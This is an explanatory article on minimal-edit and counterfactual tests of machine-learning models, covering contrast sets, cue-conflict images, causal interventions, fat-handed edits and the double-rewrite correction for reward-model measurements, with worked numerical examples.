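# What minimal-edit tests reveal about a model, and how unnatural inputs limit them

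## What is a minimal-edit test, and what is it meant to show?

A minimal-edit test is a method for finding out which features of an input a machine-learning model uses. A researcher makes a small change to an input, meant to alter one feature and leave the rest alone, and runs the model on both versions, called a contrast pair. If the output changes, the researcher takes this as evidence that the model depends on the edited feature. Linguists have long used a similar method to show that a language treats two sounds as distinct. They look for a minimal pair, two words that differ in a single sound and mean different things. Researchers now apply minimal-edit tests to image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models, for example to check reading comprehension or look for social bias.

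### Why accuracy on ordinary data is not enough

A *cue* is any property of the input, such as texture or a gendered word, that a model could use to reach its answer. In most datasets, cues occur together. Photographs of cats show both a cat's outline and its fur, and photographs of elephants show both an elephant's outline and its wrinkled grey skin. A classifier that used only the outline and one that used only the surface would give the same labels to these photographs and to new ones from the same source. They would be equally accurate, so accuracy cannot show which cue a classifier uses.

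*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) creates this situation exactly, using training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly. With two cues, colour and shape, that each have L possible values, all the combinations form a square table. The training set contains only the images on the diagonal, where colour i always appears with shape i and the label is i. A model that uses only colour and a model that uses only shape both score 100% on these images, so only off-diagonal images can distinguish them. In one illustration, which adds scale as a third cue, the trained model is shown a small blue triangle whose size belongs to class 1, shape to class 2 and colour to class 3, so the class it predicts identifies the cue it used.

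To turn this into a number, Scimeca and colleagues labelled every cell of the table according to one cue k at a time and measured the model's accuracy against those labels:

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) · Σ Pr[ f(X) = value of cue k in X ]

Here K is the number of cues and the sum runs over all L^K combinations. A model that follows cue k perfectly has acc_k = 1 and scores exactly 1/L, the chance level, on every other cue. On simple geometric figures with three classes, accuracy for colour was near 100% in all three network architectures, and in two of them the other cues sat at 33.3%, although every cue was equally predictive in the training data. On a dataset of faces, the models classified the diagonal images perfectly, but neither age, gender nor ethnicity accounted for that performance, which suggests that the models had found another, unlabelled cue. An off-diagonal test can only identify cues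 that the researcher thought to vary.

Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but they contain gaps of the same kind. SNLI is a widely used collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) points out that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test portion. A model can therefore score higher on the test portion by treating "cat" as a sign against entailment. Collecting more data in the same way would reproduce the gap, so the missing combinations have to be created on purpose.

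### Three designs

One design changes an input so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Gardner and colleagues proposed that the people who build a dataset should edit some of its test items by hand in this way. Each item then has a small group of close variants, called a contrast set. One of their examples comes from NLVR2, a visual reasoning dataset in which a model sees two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one of the images. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly" coloured to "differently" coloured makes the sentence false, as does substituting another photograph.

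A model that ignores the edited word gives the same answer to both halves of a pair and still gets one of them right. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which every answer is correct. On NLVR2, a strong model of the time scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but got every answer right in only 30.1% of the sets. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which presents a contrast set for detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English text, likewise notes that a model that gets exactly one half of every pair right has 50% accuracy and zero consistency. On that set, a strong language model with a suitable prompt reached the maximum score, while the consistency of lightweight classical models was at most 0.82, so the low scores from 2020 are weak evidence about current systems.

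The pattern of failures can also suggest which cue a model is using. A parser with 95.7% accuracy on a standard benchmark was tested on what the phrase beginning with "with" attaches to in sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". Its consistency on pairs like this was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues infer that it relied on how strongly "demanded", "talks" and "with" are associated, and hardly at all on the words that followed. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, they also measured human accuracy, which was 94.3% on film reviews before editing and 93.9% after, though on one reading comprehension dataset it fell from 95.2 to 88.4. They note that a contrast set can reveal that a model departs from the right answers near an item, but passing it cannot confirm that the model is right everywhere nearby.

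Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the same design on a larger scale and used the results for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, the text stayed coherent, and nothing changed without need. Simple linear classifiers that had learned from 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on original reviews and 51%, no better than guessing, on the revised ones. These classifiers had given weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which go with positive and negative reviews but which the workers saw no reason to touch. Training on originals and revisions together breaks that association, because the same "horror" now appears under both verdicts. (BERT, a larger pretrained language model, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.)

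In a second design, the researcher instead starts from the output the *model* should give and looks for a small edit that produces it, whether or not the true answer changes. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) automated this search in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*. Their program finds the words that most affect the model's output, blanks them out, and has a second language model fill the blanks, given the desired label. It varies how much of the text it blanks out and stops when the prediction flips. One review in their study praises a film's acting and characters at length and ends with the rating 7/10. Changing only the rating, to 4/10, flipped the prediction from positive to negative. Across 902 reviews with very small edits, the program removed low ratings and inserted high ones unusually often when the target was "positive", and did the reverse when it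 was "negative". Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review includes a rating, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

In recent versions of the test, a language model edits an input to flip its own prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal edit as the input x′ closest to the original x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Across ten models of different sizes, the share of edits that flipped the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edit must also be minimal, because a larger edit than necessary doesn't show which part of it caused the flip. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models flipped their predictions with needlessly large edits when the prompt left the size open, and mostly made edits too small to flip them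 when the prompt demanded a minimal edit.

The third design uses a cue-conflict stimulus, a single input in which two cues point to different answers. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Their best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard image classifier (ResNet-50) labeled the unedited cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labeled the hybrid "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Style transfer alters nearly every pixel, so the edit is minimal only in the sense that it is meant to replace the texture and keep the shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture without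 adding a conflicting one. They considered those results confounded, because networks perform poorly on images so unlike their training photographs.

Researchers use all of these designs to try to measure a model's *reliance* on a cue, meaning how much its output depends on the cue, relative to a stated comparison and a stated set of inputs. The comparison and inputs need to be stated because, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a model may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient in the hybrid image, and still depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs. They prefer cue suppression, which weakens a single cue and measures the loss of accuracy. Whether a model follows texture over shape in style-transferred images is a separate question from whether it loses more accuracy without texture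 than without shape.

### Edits as interventions

In causal inference terms, a minimal edit is an attempt at an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally cause it. Kaushik and colleagues describe their revisions this way. In a natural photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur always agree because the same cat caused both. A researcher who paints on the texture by hand breaks that link. If nothing else has changed, any difference in the output is an effect of the texture.

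Separating two cues often requires combining them in ways that don't occur in the world. An image of a cat in elephant skin, for example, may be an *off-manifold* input, one unlike anything the process behind the training data would produce. Natural photographs occupy a thin region, the manifold, among all possible arrays of pixels, and most changes lead out of it. Ross and colleagues had the same concern about text. They wanted their edits to be fluent so that a flip would not result from unnatural language, and they checked that the edited reviews were about as predictable to a separate language model as the originals.

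A small example makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that a classifier decides between "cat" and "elephant" by computing a score

z = a·s + b·t + h

and answers "cat" when z is positive. The variable s stands for shape and t for texture; each is +1 for cat and −1 for elephant. The weights a and b are the model's reliance on the two cues. The last term, h, is the model's response to traces of editing, such as smeared colours or broken contours, and it is 0 on natural images.

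In natural images s = t, so the score is a + b for every cat and −(a + b) for every elephant. Natural images therefore determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights, no matter how many one collects. The following table shows three classifiers with a + b = 2.5 and how each would classify an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture (s = +1, t = −1).

| a (shape) | b (texture) | Natural cat | Natural elephant | Conflict image, h = 0 | Conflict image, h = 0.8 |
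|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.7 |

Suppose the true classifier is the one in the middle row, with a = 1 and b = 1.5. If editing left no traces, the conflict image would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the model would output "elephant", and the researcher would correctly conclude that texture has the larger weight. But if the traces of editing push the score towards "cat", with h = 0.8, the image scores 1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and the model outputs "cat". It then looks shape-reliant although texture has the larger weight. Knowing the exact score would not help. A researcher who assumes that h is zero would take a − b to be 0.3, combine it with a + b = 2.5, and get a = 1.4 and b = 1.1, which puts the weights in the wrong order. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, so finding h takes a further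 measurement, e.g. a placebo edit, which disturbs the image equally but leaves the cue alone.

The size of h in practice has to be measured, but editing does leave traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though the people who wrote the revisions were told to keep them coherent. This shows that the traces exist, but it doesn't prove that a sentiment classifier reacts to them.

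Any minimal-edit result therefore raises two questions: whether the edit changed only the cue, and whether the model responded to the cue or to the oddity of the edited input. Both remain open in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025), a preprint that tested language models on 50 programming problems. Ismailov and Asanova swapped pivotal words such as "max" and "min" in the problem statements, in up to ten cumulative steps, and ran the resulting programs against the tests for the *original* problems. They counted a program that failed those tests as having adapted to the new wording, and reported an adaptation rate of 54%. However, the function's name stayed the same and could still describe the old task, so a model that kept to the old solution may have been following the name. With a neutral name, the pass rate on the old tests dropped from 46% to 34%. A program can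 also fail the old tests either because it solves the new problem or because, after several swaps, the model could not make sense of the statement and wrote code that solves neither problem.

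## Does changing pixels or words change the feature itself?

An edited photograph raises two causal questions about a classifier. The first is how its output depends on the pixels it receives. The second is how its output depends on a *latent factor*, a property of the depicted world that gives rise to the pixels, such as a person's age. The same questions apply to text, where words replace pixels and the latent factor might be a reviewer's opinion of a film.

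A contrast pair measures exactly how changing the pixels changes the model's output. The researcher sets the model's whole input, first to x and then to x′, so f(x′) − f(x) is the effect of replacing x with x′. (If the outputs are partly random, the researcher has to average over repeated runs.) This requires no assumption about the world, and it holds however strange x′ looks. But it holds only for the pair tested, and "the person now looks older" is the researcher's description of the difference. To measure the effect of age, the researcher would also need to establish what the photograph would have looked like had the person been older, and running the model cannot show that.

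### Two causal graphs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, draw this distinction for models whose inputs are named quantities, such as the columns of a table. In ordinary use, arrows run from the real features of an object to the model's inputs, which copy them, and from the inputs to the output. The real features may also cause one another or share causes. When a researcher sets the "age" input by hand, the arrow from real age to that input disappears and the other inputs keep their natural values. Nobody has become older. The effect can therefore be calculated without knowing how the real features affect one another:

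E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here Y is the output, T is the set of inputs the researcher fixes, and do(...) marks an intervention. The right-hand side averages over the remaining inputs as they naturally occur together.

An intervention on real age gives a different graph. It removes the arrows into real age but keeps the arrows from real age to the "age" input, income, health and anything else that real age affects. Those inputs change, and the output responds to all of them.

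Janzing and colleagues give an example in which confusing observation with intervention produces a false result. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output doesn't depend on x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging what each contributes over every order of adding them. For the input (1, 1), the credit to divide is 1/2, the amount by which the output exceeds its average. If the researcher estimates a missing input from the known one, adding x₂ = 1 first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of 1/4. If the researcher instead draws the missing input independently, as an intervention would, x₂ gets a credit of 0.

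The credit of 1/4 also doesn't measure the effect of changing the second feature in the world. That change would affect the output if the second feature causes the first, but not if the first causes the second or something else causes both. The data look the same in all three cases, so *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds assumed causal relations between the real features into the explanation and doesn't separate those features from the model's inputs.

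The right quantity to measure depends on the researcher's purpose. The argument of Janzing and colleagues seems right for finding out what the program computes. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a lender's model uses a stand-in for race, such as neighbourhood. Editing a race input that the model ignores would show no effect, although race still affects who gets a loan. Intervening on inputs can also produce off-manifold inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this dispute as unsettled and notes that forcing a feature and observing it give the same answer only when the features are mutually independent.

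### Visual causes

Unlike a spreadsheet, which can record age in its own column, a photograph has no single pixel for age. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) work out what it means for an image feature to have an effect when only the pixels can be set. They point out that pixels constitute a feature rather than cause it, as atoms constitute a table, so nobody can change the feature without changing the pixels.

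The theory concerns a behaviour T, of a person, an animal, a neuron or a machine, that either occurs or doesn't. Hidden variables in the world generate the image, and some of them may also affect T directly. In the running example, one fair coin decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes T more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on T, but when its coin lands heads, the bar appears and T also becomes more likely. The vertical bar therefore predicts T without causing it, as a barometer predicts the weather. To illustrate, suppose the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the vertical bar's coin lands heads.

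| Image | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when a researcher sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The numbers in the last column don't depend on the vertical bar because drawing one doesn't change the coin. Grouping images by the middle column gives four classes, which Chalupka and colleagues call the observational partition, and grouping them by the last column gives the two classes of the causal partition. The *visual cause* of T is the variable whose value is an image's causal class, in this case whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

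In the table, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. This is true of almost all probability distributions that fit the model and share a given observational partition (the Causal Coarsening Theorem). The proof assumes discrete variables, a behaviour that comes after the image, and an image that does not depict the behaviour. There would be an exception if the horizontal bar and the first coin each added 0.4 to the probability of T. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then both go with T half the time, but setting the image to one or the other would give T with probability 0.3 or 0.7, respectively. Such exceptions require the parameters to satisfy an equation exactly, and the solutions take up zero volume in the space of distributions.

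The theorem means fewer experiments, because testing one image from each observational class is enough. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that "zero volume" is reassuring only to someone who accepts volume as a measure of how common distributions are. Near ties are also a problem in practice. With contributions of 0.41 and 0.39, the theorem holds, but the researcher needs enough data to tell 0.51 from 0.49. Kinney and Watson add that the method separates causes whose effects differ only trivially. In their example, it would treat smoking Marlboro and smoking other brands as different causes of death because the chances of dying before fifty are 2.6% and 2.4%.

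An ordinary image classifier is a simpler case because it receives only the image. No hidden variable can affect its output except through the image, so the observational and causal partitions are the same. The visual cause of its output is the grouping of images by the output they produce, and that grouping need not match any feature people have a word for. Chalupka and colleagues therefore require an intervention on a feature to do more than change pixels. The new image must have the new value of the visual cause and keep the old value of whatever else predicts the behaviour. They acknowledge that sometimes no such image exists.

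### The smallest edit that changes the cause

Their *manipulator function* takes an image i and a desired causal class k and returns the closest image in that class:

M(i, k) = the image j with C(j) = k that minimises d(i, j)

C is the visual cause, and d measures the distance between images. In the experiments, d is based on squared pixel differences. The function does not check that other features stay the same, but choosing the closest image is a heuristic that makes this more likely.

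A program learns the function in a loop. First, a neural network learns to predict the causal class of an image. The program then searches for small changes that the network predicts will move an image into another class. It shows the edited images to the person or system under study, adds the responses to the training data and repeats the process. In a test with the two kinds of bar, almost 40% of the first round's edits failed to change the behaviour. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the program had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one.

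A second experiment used handwritten digits, with human annotators as the system under study. The program had to turn one digit into another, such as a 9 into a 0, with as little change as possible. The edits became larger as they became more successful, because changing a digit means redrawing whole strokes. The smallest edit that flipped the network's classification at the start was often too small to change the digit that people saw. So the smallest edit that flips a classifier may not change what the image depicts.

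Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, raise the related problem that a search for edits that flip a prediction often alters features that merely correlate with the label, such as the shape of a traffic sign rather than what is written on it. Their method estimates these features from the classifier's internal representation and penalises any edit that changes them. The penalty makes the edits look more sensible, but it also makes them less useful for measuring what the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on the sign's shape, the penalty discourages the edits that would reveal this. The method also assumes that the causal and the merely correlated features are independent, which is false in the many datasets where they occur together.

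### Computing what the image would have been

To ask what a photograph would have looked like had the person been older, researchers use a structural causal model. It consists of background variables, which the model doesn't explain, and a function for each remaining variable that computes it from its causes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from the actual photograph.
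2. Intervene on the factor to give it its new value.
3. Run the functions again with the same background variables, so that every effect of the factor is updated and everything else stays as it was.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, use an example with age, gender and grey hair. Age affects hair colour. Age and gender don't affect each other, but they are correlated in the imagined dataset, where 60% of the old people and 40% of the young people are men. An editor that has learned this correlation may turn a woman into a man when it makes her older. A faithful counterfactual keeps her gender and sometimes turns her hair grey. An edit that changes as few pixels as possible would add some wrinkles and leave her hair unchanged.

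It is harder to say how often the hair should turn grey. In the dataset, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. One possible model treats each person's hair colour in youth and in old age as independent. Under this model, a photograph of a young man without grey hair gives no information about his hair colour in old age, so if he were old, his hair would be grey with probability 0.4. Pan and Bareinboim compare this model with two others that fit the same data.

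| How grey hair arises | Young people with grey hair | Old people with grey hair | Chance that this man would be grey if old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws for youth and old age | 20% | 40% | 0.40 |
| One cause that acts at any age, and another that acts only in old age | 20% | 40% | 0.25 |
| A background cause of age also affects hair, but age itself does not | 20% | 40% | 0 |

The first two models even have the same causal diagram, which shows which variables cause which. Pan and Bareinboim prove that, in general, labeled images are not enough to determine the distribution of counterfactual images, even with a correct causal diagram. Features without labels have the same problem. Two models can fit all the data equally well even if changing a person's age never affects whether they smile in one model and always reverses it in the other.

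Given the causal diagram and the percentages above, the man's chance of grey hair must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. If we also assume that ageing never turns grey hair back to its old colour, the chance is exactly 0.25. The model with separate draws violates this assumption, because a young man who is already grey would have only a 40% chance of being grey when old. Pan and Bareinboim aim for edits whose chosen features stay within such bounds, which is a weaker goal than finding the one true counterfactual.

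This difference affects what a researcher can conclude from a test. Suppose a classifier labels a face "over 60" exactly when the hair is grey. Adding only wrinkles never changes its output, so a researcher can correctly conclude that wrinkles alone don't affect the output. But a researcher who labelled that edit "age" would wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on age, when a faithful change of age would flip it in at least a quarter of such cases.

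Edited text has the same ambiguity. The revised film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues change the verdict and keep whatever still fits it. A reviewer who had disliked the film might have described other scenes or written half as much. The revised review is a good input for testing whether a classifier responds to words of praise and blame, but it may not be what the reviewer would have written.

### How well recent image editors do

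*Causal-Adapter* (2026) presents an editor that carries out the three steps with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Running the model backwards turns a photograph into noise, which stands in for the background variables. A separate component uses a causal graph to update the attributes that depend on the edited one. The model then generates a new image from the same noise.

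The following table gives F1 scores for edits to 400 photographs of faces. Classifiers judged the edited images, and F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 100. The diagonal shows whether the intended change appeared, and the other cells show whether the remaining attributes had the values they should have.

| Edited attribute | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
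| Age | **58.8** | 100 | 99.7 | 80.0 |
| Gender | 91.3 | **99.8** | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| Beard | 94.4 | 74.5 | **53.4** | 66.7 |
| Baldness | 89.4 | 91.1 | 97.8 | **59.8** |

The editor nearly always succeeded in changing gender but did much worse on the other three edits. The success scores on the full test set of almost 20,000 faces were nearly the same. On a higher-resolution dataset, the editor scored 99.3 for eyeglasses and 94.2 for smiles, so the difficulty depends heavily on the attribute. Stronger guidance towards the requested change raised the score for age from 42.0 to 63.4 but made the images less realistic. Confining the edit to the relevant part of the face made the images more realistic but lowered the score for baldness on the test set from 58.8 to 51.4.

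The most striking side effect is the gender score of 74.5 after an edit to the beard. The score doesn't show whether the editor made women's faces more masculine when it gave them beards, or whether the classifier used for scoring, which was trained on ordinary photographs, treated a beard as evidence of a man. A classifier can show that an edit left gender alone only if it doesn't itself use the beard to recognise gender, and that kind of reliance is what a minimal-edit test is supposed to measure. An older method, which its developers had tuned against a classifier, scored 65.4 on age, higher than *Causal-Adapter*, but its images contained artefacts that suited the classifier.

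Editing by text prompt alone was less reliable. The instruction "old" also gave a man glasses, but only under one of two wordings used to describe the original photograph. Both the prompt experiments and *Causal-Adapter* use Stable Diffusion, an open generator much older than the commercial editors of 2026, so newer systems may do better.

A synthetic dataset allows a cleaner check because the laws of optics determine the right answer. Each image shows a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. Moving the light should move the shadow and leave the pendulum where it is. After such an edit, the average error in the pendulum's angle was 0.183 without a causal graph and 0.035 with the correct one. A graph with one wrong arrow did almost as well on the pendulum's angle, at 0.040, but doubled the error in the shadow's length, from 0.051 to 0.104. With photographs of faces, no comparable law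 determines which people would have gone grey, so a similar error could go unnoticed.

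## What can be concluded when one edit changes several features?

An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes the cue under test and also other features that can affect the output by their own routes. For example, an edit that gives a woman in a photograph a beard might also make the rest of her face look more masculine. In *Learning Optimal Interventions*, Mueller, Reshef and colleagues (2017) use the phrase for unintended side effects on variables that an intervention does not target. They apply their method to suggesting revisions to text, and for most of their analysis they assume that no such side effects occur. Researchers who interpret contrast pairs often make the same assumption without stating it.

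### What an intervention has to leave alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed for a proper intervention. The intervention, I, changes a variable X to show whether X affects Y. In a minimal-edit test, I is the edit, X is the cue and Y is the model's output.

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
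- M2: I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

M1 is easy to meet because the researcher writes the edited input. M3 causes little trouble if the researcher edits every input in the sample and compares each with its own original. A fat-handed edit violates M2. For example, if the edit also lengthens a text, and the model responds to length, the edit affects the output by a route that bypasses the cue. The edit also violates M4, because it changes length, which is another cause of the output.

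Under the exception in M4, the same change can be a side effect for one question and not for another. For example, an edit that ages a face may also turn the hair grey. The grey hair is a side effect if the question is only about wrinkles, but not if the question is about age, because greying is one of the ways age affects the output.

### One value, several ways of setting it

Some variables are ambiguous to manipulate, even for an experimenter with perfect control. In an invented example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

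| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" may produce a 0.1 or a 0.8 probability of heart disease, depending on whether the treatment raises HDL or LDL. In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which puts the overall rate of heart disease at about 48%. The same instruction could therefore sharply lower or raise the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call this an *ambiguous manipulation* and point out that a randomised trial would not reveal it. In a trial of a drug that raises HDL, researchers would find a probability of 0.1 and could not tell from the results that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have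 given 0.8.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Setting the total to medium then has a single effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends only on HDL.

The assumption that holds in the second version and fails in the first is *treatment variation irrelevance*, which says that every way of setting a variable to a given value has the same effect. If Y(x, v) is the outcome when an experimenter sets X to x by method v, then

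Y(x, v) = Y(x, v′) for any two methods v and v′.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, note that researchers generally make an assumption of this kind, whether or not they state it. It fails easily outside the laboratory. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for three months and others soon stop, so starting alone doesn't determine the baby's weight at three months.

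Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the problem is unavoidable for text, because information in a prompt always has some particular wording. A researcher who wants to tell a language model that a patient is female can write "patient gender: female" or change the pronouns throughout the case notes. The two versions contain different words in different places, and the model may respond to those differences as well as to the patient's gender. Yang and colleagues accept that anyone can list the words that changed, but it remains unclear how many other properties of the prompt changed with them.

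### A review that becomes longer as well as more positive

Suppose that a model scores film reviews by the formula

score = 3p + 0.02n

where p is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and n is the number of words. The effect of positivity is 3. A researcher who doesn't know the formula takes a negative review of 100 words and has a language model make it positive. The rewrite replaces the complaints with praise, but it also adds detail and comes to 150 words.

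Original: 3·0 + 0.02·100 = 2

Rewrite: 3·1 + 0.02·150 = 6

The measured effect is 4, of which 3 comes from positivity and 1 from the 50 extra words. If positivity had no effect, the same pair would still show an effect of 1. If positivity still added 3 but each extra word subtracted 0.06, the two effects would cancel (3 − 0.06·50 = 0), and the researcher would wrongly conclude that positivity doesn't matter.

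The simplest remedy is to ask only about the effect of the exact edit. "This rewrite raised the score by 4" is true whatever else changed, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about positivity or any other rewrite.

To reach a broader conclusion, a researcher can make the review positive in several ways. Swapping only the adjectives might add no words and raise the score by 3, adding a sentence of praise might add 20 words and raise it by 3.4, and the full rewrite raises it by 4. These differences show that the method matters. Identical results would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the methods would all give 4 if they each added 50 words. This approach therefore assumes that the versions don't share a side effect. Yang and colleagues also propose comparing the test edit with harmless paraphrases, which can show that the edit has a larger effect than ordinary rewording but not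 which of its features is responsible.

The same three results also let the researcher adjust for length. They lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of added words, starting at 3 with no added words and rising by 0.02 per word. To find this line, the researcher has to suspect that length matters, measure it, and have versions that differ in it. The calculation also assumes that each extra word has the same effect, and that the extra words are only a side effect of the editing. Suppose people write more about films they like, and the question is how the score would have differed had this reviewer liked the film. Then adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

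### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to correct for an edit's side effects without listing them. They study reward models, which score language models' responses and are often used to train them. To measure the effect of sentiment, for example, they have a language model rewrite each response to the opposite sentiment, then rewrite the result back. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score. If the rewriter corrects spelling whenever it edits a text, both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction doesn't contribute to the difference in scores.

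Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. Second, they add to the score separately, so their contribution doesn't depend on the attribute. The review example shows what the first assumption excludes. In each row below, the negative original has 100 words, the positive first rewrite has 150, and the true effect is 3.

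| What the rewriter does to length | Words in second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings every text to 150 words | 150 | 4 | 3 |
| Adds 50 words each time | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Adds 50 words with praise, removes them with criticism | 100 | 4 | 4 |

Rewriting twice gives the right answer in the top row. In the middle row, it overcorrects because the side effects accumulate. (If the original review were positive, the error would go the other way, so the two errors could cancel in a balanced sample.) In the bottom row, it makes no difference. If positive rewrites are longer *because* they are positive, the rewriter adds words when making a review positive and removes them when making it negative.

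The second assumption matters when features interact. Suppose each word adds 0.04 to the score of a positive review and 0.02 to the score of a negative one, and making a 100-word review positive raises its score by 5. At 150 words, the same change would raise the score by 6. If the rewriter turns the 100-word original into two 150-word versions, one positive and one negative, their scores will differ by 6. This is the effect of positivity on texts with the rewriter's habits rather than on the original texts.

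To test the method where they could predict the answer, Reber and colleagues put spelling mistakes into film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. They expected the mistakes to lower a reward model's scores and the first letter to have no effect. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. A rewrite beginning with "Great" scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite, which began with "It" again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. This is a favourable case, though, because the rewriter (GPT-4o) corrected nearly all spelling mistakes in both directions,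 as in the top row of the table.

Reber and colleagues also use the second rewrite as a check. If each rewrite changed only the sentiment, the second should restore the original scores, but on a dataset of chatbot responses it didn't. The check can detect lasting side effects such as corrected spelling. It would miss the side effect in the bottom row of the table, because the second rewrite removes the added words and brings the score back to 2.

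This limits one of the more striking results from Reber and colleagues. For several leading reward models of the time, a plain comparison of longer and shorter responses gave a much larger effect of length than rewriting twice did. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. But a rewriter that lengthens a response has to add something, such as an example or a qualification, and it may remove the same material when it shortens the response again. The first assumption is therefore doubtful for length.

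The method also can't show that the intended change took place. In one of their examples, a reviewer "gave this movie a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst movie. The positive rewrite calls it the best movie but keeps the 2. If a classifier relied only on ratings, as Ross and colleagues suspected of theirs, its output would not change after this edit, and a researcher might conclude that sentiment doesn't affect it. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

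### Names on job applications

Studies of discrimination face a similar problem. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name is more common among white or black people, and compare how often employers reply. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) recounts how Greiner and Rubin justified such designs. Because nobody can assign race, they shifted the question to the perception of race, which a name can change.

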